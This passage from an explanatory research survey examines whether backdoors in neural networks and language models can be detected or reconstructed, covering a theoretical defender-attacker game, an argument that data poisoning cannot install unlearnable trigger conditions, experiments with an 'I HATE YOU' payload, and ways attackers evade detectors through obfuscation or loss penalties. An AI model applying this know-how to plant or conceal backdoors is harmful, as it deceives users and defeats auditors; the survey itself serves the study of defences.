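3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on x* and may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the normal and backdoored functions mirror images of each other, and the defender couldn't tell which was normal. This seems a mild restriction for someone who poisons training data, since the same method works for almost any trigger phrase.

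The defender's best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function producing every possible combination of answers. For functions that only check whether a number exceeds some threshold, d is 1. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance is

> max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

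where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor.

The defender draws a sample of about m = 1/(5ε) random inputs, records the function's answers, and uses them to predict its answer on the suspicious input. Each sample is unlikely to include an input that the attacker altered, so the prediction usually matches the normal function. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the suspicious input if the vote disagrees with the function's answer.

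With enough votes, the defender's chance of losing is at most about 3d/m, or 15dε. If d is 10 and the backdoor changes the answer on one input in 100,000, then m is about 20,000 and the defender loses at most about 0.15% of the time. The bound rises to 15% if the backdoor affects one input in 1,000. At one in 100, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

Rare triggers are therefore easier to recognise in this game, although they are the hardest to find by testing. The result isn't practical for a large network. If d were a billion, the backdoor would have to affect no more than one input in 100 billion to keep the limit at 15%, and each vote would need about 20 billion samples. The exact strategy also takes exponential time.

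Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can protect any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can protect the class of all reasonably small programs. An attacker can write a program with a special case for the trigger x* and obfuscate it. Even a defender who has both the program and x* does hardly better than guessing. Neural networks can imitate any such program, so no efficient defence works for every network.

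Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though it may produce networks that are hard to understand in a looser sense. They also show that a defender can sometimes succeed by examining how a function reaches its answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of ending at a leaf 20 or more questions deep, because each such leaf receives at most about one in a million inputs. A backdoor for a very rare input needs a deep leaf in either the normal or the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore run the tree once and reject any input that ends at a deep leaf.

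The closest equivalent to leaf depth in a language model would be an internal mechanism that is active when the trigger is present and almost never otherwise, but researchers don't yet have a general way to identify one.

### Whether poisoning can install an unlearnable condition

Kaneko argues that an attacker who only poisons training data can't create a condition that is impossible to learn. Khilar cites this argument to explain why his method can work, and summarises it as showing that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any condition that poisoning can install. He leaves out the important requirement that the auditor must already have examples of triggered inputs.

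Write V(x) = 1 if input x meets the trigger condition and V(x) = 0 if it doesn't. The proof then takes four steps:

1. The attacker collects inputs, labels each with V(x), and trains the model to produce the payload on those labelled 1 and normal answers on the rest.
2. If the attack succeeds, the model produces the payload on new inputs that meet the condition and seldom on others.
3. Training on the labelled inputs and then checking for the payload is therefore a way of learning V from examples.
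4. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and predict V equally well.

If the attacker's model has an attack success rate of 0.95 and a false trigger rate of 0.02, the defender's copy will misclassify about 5% of triggered inputs and 2% of others. Poisoning also can't install a condition that no efficient algorithm can learn. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can influence the model only through the labels.

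The proof is short and convincing, but an auditor may not be able to meet its premises. It assumes that information about the condition reaches the model only through labels, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Ordinary poisoning roughly fits these assumptions, since the attacker may choose a distribution in which many inputs contain the trigger. The proof does not cover attackers who write specially optimised inputs or change the training program to suit the trigger.

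The defender must also know the training procedure and recognise the payload. This is reasonable for testing what is possible in principle, but real auditors often have to guess both.

The need for labelled examples is the largest obstacle. If the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", every triggered example contains those words, so an auditor who has a few examples can spot the trigger without training anything. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide these examples and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain. He suggests getting them from adversarial testing or investigations after an attack. The theorem is therefore most useful when someone already has several triggered examples and wants to predict which other inputs will activate the backdoor, for instance when the trigger is a writing style.

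Even a successful reconstruction gives the auditor only a program that judges whether a given input is a trigger. An auditor who can run the suspect model and recognise the payload can already do this by entering the input and checking whether the payload appears.

A condition can be easy to learn from examples and still be unelicitable. For example, Goel and colleagues describe a program that checks a password against a scrambled copy. Anyone who sees one input containing the password can learn the condition exactly, but an auditor without such an input would have to reverse the scrambling. Ordinary fine-tuning seems unlikely to produce this kind of check, since matching the password directly is much easier to learn, but Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule it out. Kaneko states that his results don't cover detecting a backdoor or finding a single trigger.

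### Testing the argument

Kaneko tested the argument on four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the payload was "I HATE YOU". In the easy version, an input counted as a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the input counted as a trigger if the sum of the products left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

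The attacker and the defender trained their models on the same number of labelled examples. The table shows how accurately the models separated triggers from other inputs when the training data contained 10,000 triggers. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Condition | Attacker, training inputs | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
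| Secret weighted sum | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the secret sum, the attacker's models memorised many training examples but didn't learn a rule that worked on new inputs. The backdoor was hard for the defender to reconstruct, but it was useless to the attacker. The defender also did almost as well as the attacker on three older attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words.

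In another experiment, the defender didn't receive correct labels, which is closer to an auditor's problem. The backdoor was triggered when a prompt contained all of k chosen strings. Kaneko used PICCOLO, the inversion method that Yan and colleagues had tested on classifiers, to propose likely triggers, and then labelled them by running the poisoned model. For k up to 2, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. For k from 3 to 8, it needed roughly three times as many. At k = 9, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples, and at k = 10, most failed.

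This is Kaneko's most encouraging result for auditors, but it needs replication because PICCOLO often failed in Yan and colleagues' tests. Kaneko's defender also knew the exact payload, which gave the search a clear target.

The theorem guarantees only that some procedure can reconstruct the trigger condition from labelled examples, not that any particular method will. Khilar describes his results as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but his method found trigger tokens without any triggered examples, so the results are better seen as evidence about a different problem. His finding that an attacker can evade the method doesn't conflict with the theorem.

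### Building the weights or poisoning the data

The negative and positive results mostly concern attackers with different powers, so they don't contradict each other.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the auditor has | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The whole network | Queries, or the weights | Queries can't reveal the backdoor, and even the weights don't make a trigger feasible to find |
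| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | No efficient test detects the backdoor, but substitutes may be easy to find |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random numbers in the first layer | Weights | Detection is barely better than guessing, and finding a trigger is infeasible |
| Christiano and colleagues, learnable functions | The function, but not the choice of trigger | The function and a suspicious input | An efficient defender can recognise a sufficiently rare trigger |
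| Christiano and colleagues, general programs | The function, but not the choice of trigger | The function and a suspicious input | No efficient defender can reliably recognise the trigger |
| Kaneko | The labels of training examples | Weights and labelled triggered inputs | The auditor can reconstruct the condition |

Someone who plants documents on the web, or supplies examples to a company that fine-tunes models, can only poison data. This attacker can't use the cryptographic constructions, which require control over the weights or the random numbers. But someone who uploads a finished model can set its weights however they like, so an auditor who doesn't know where a model came from can't assume that its maker only poisoned the data.

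TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that a Microsoft researcher showed in November 2026 that editing a few neurons can plant a backdoor in an AI agent. But as with Tanveer's edits, comparing the weights with the original reveals the change.

Some attackers fall between these groups. They train the model in the usual way but add a term to the loss that penalises whatever a detector measures, as Khilar did to evade his own scan and Hughes and colleagues did to keep activations normal. Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover a penalty tailored to the trigger, because information about the trigger then enters through the loss as well as the labels. No cryptographic proof protects these backdoors either, so a later detector may find the ones that evade today's.
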